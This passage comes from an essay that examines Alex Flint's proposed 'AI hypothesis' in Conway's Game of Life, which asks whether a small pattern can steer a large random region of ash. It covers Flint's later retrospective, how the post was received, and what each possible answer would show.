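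They leave open whether, for some class of contexts, a robust pattern has to be "agent-like", for example by doing something like perception. This is close to a version of the AI hypothesis that somebody might prove. A theorem would still need a definition of perception for an arrangement of cells, which neither they nor Flint has given.

### Flint's later view

Flint later reviewed the post for LessWrong's retrospective on its 2021 posts, whose voting results appeared in February 2023. He wrote that the most important question was whether a relatively small object in the physical world could steer a relatively large region into a desired state. He used Life to make that question concrete. He summarized his main point by saying that the feasibility of such systems may be a basic principle for describing the physical world. In that summary, he didn't repeat the claim that they must work by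 perception and cognition.

Whether small patterns can steer large regions under a given set of laws is an interesting fact about those laws, whatever we call the patterns. This is the more defensible part of the argument, since most of the objections concern the name "AI" and the claim about mechanism.

In the same retrospective, Alex Altair praised the post and credited it with prompting the work on clearing ash. When another reader asked how he knew, Flint could cite only Dave Greene's comment and a few private messages from people interested in experimenting. The argument seems to have attracted little attention since. The latest post listed as linking to it is from April 2023. Hobbyists have kept looking for clearing reactions without referring to agency.

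### What each outcome would show

| Answer to the control question | AI hypothesis in Life | Influence as a definition of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and a simple routine is enough | False | Includes machines that few people would call AI |
| Yes, but only for a machine that models its surroundings | True | Includes only agents, but still misses some |
| No, because debris can't be cleared | True only because no such pattern exists | Excludes everything in Life, however intelligent |
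| No proof either way | Undecided | Remains a proposal |

If a small pattern can steer a large random region, a simple routine seems the most likely way to do it, because ash is so uniform. One working example of such a routine would refute the hypothesis for Life, but not for the physical universe, where a machine needs fuel and encounters far more varied surroundings.

The second outcome would be the best one for Flint, but it would be very hard to establish. Finding an intelligent machine that draws the face wouldn't be enough, because a simpler one might do the same. Somebody would have to prove that every simpler machine fails, which requires an exact definition of "simpler". One option is to limit how much memory each copy of the machine has. Such a proof might show that a machine needs a lot of memory, but not that it has to plan, because a long list of recipes takes memory too.

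If the answer is no, the hypothesis would be true only because there would be no successful patterns to serve as counterexamples. The answer would still be informative about Life, because Scott Aaronson's complaint about computers with almost no power over their surroundings would apply there, at least when the surroundings are random. Flint's thought that some laws of physics might not permit AI would need rewording, since an AI could still run behind its border of blocks and the laws would only prevent it from expanding.

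Nobody has proved this either way. The question has a definite answer once we fix the target, the tolerance and the reliability, because the grid and the number of steps are finite. But trying every setting with every exterior would take 2<sup>*N*</sup> runs, where *N* is 10<sup>60</sup>, so brute force will never find the answer.
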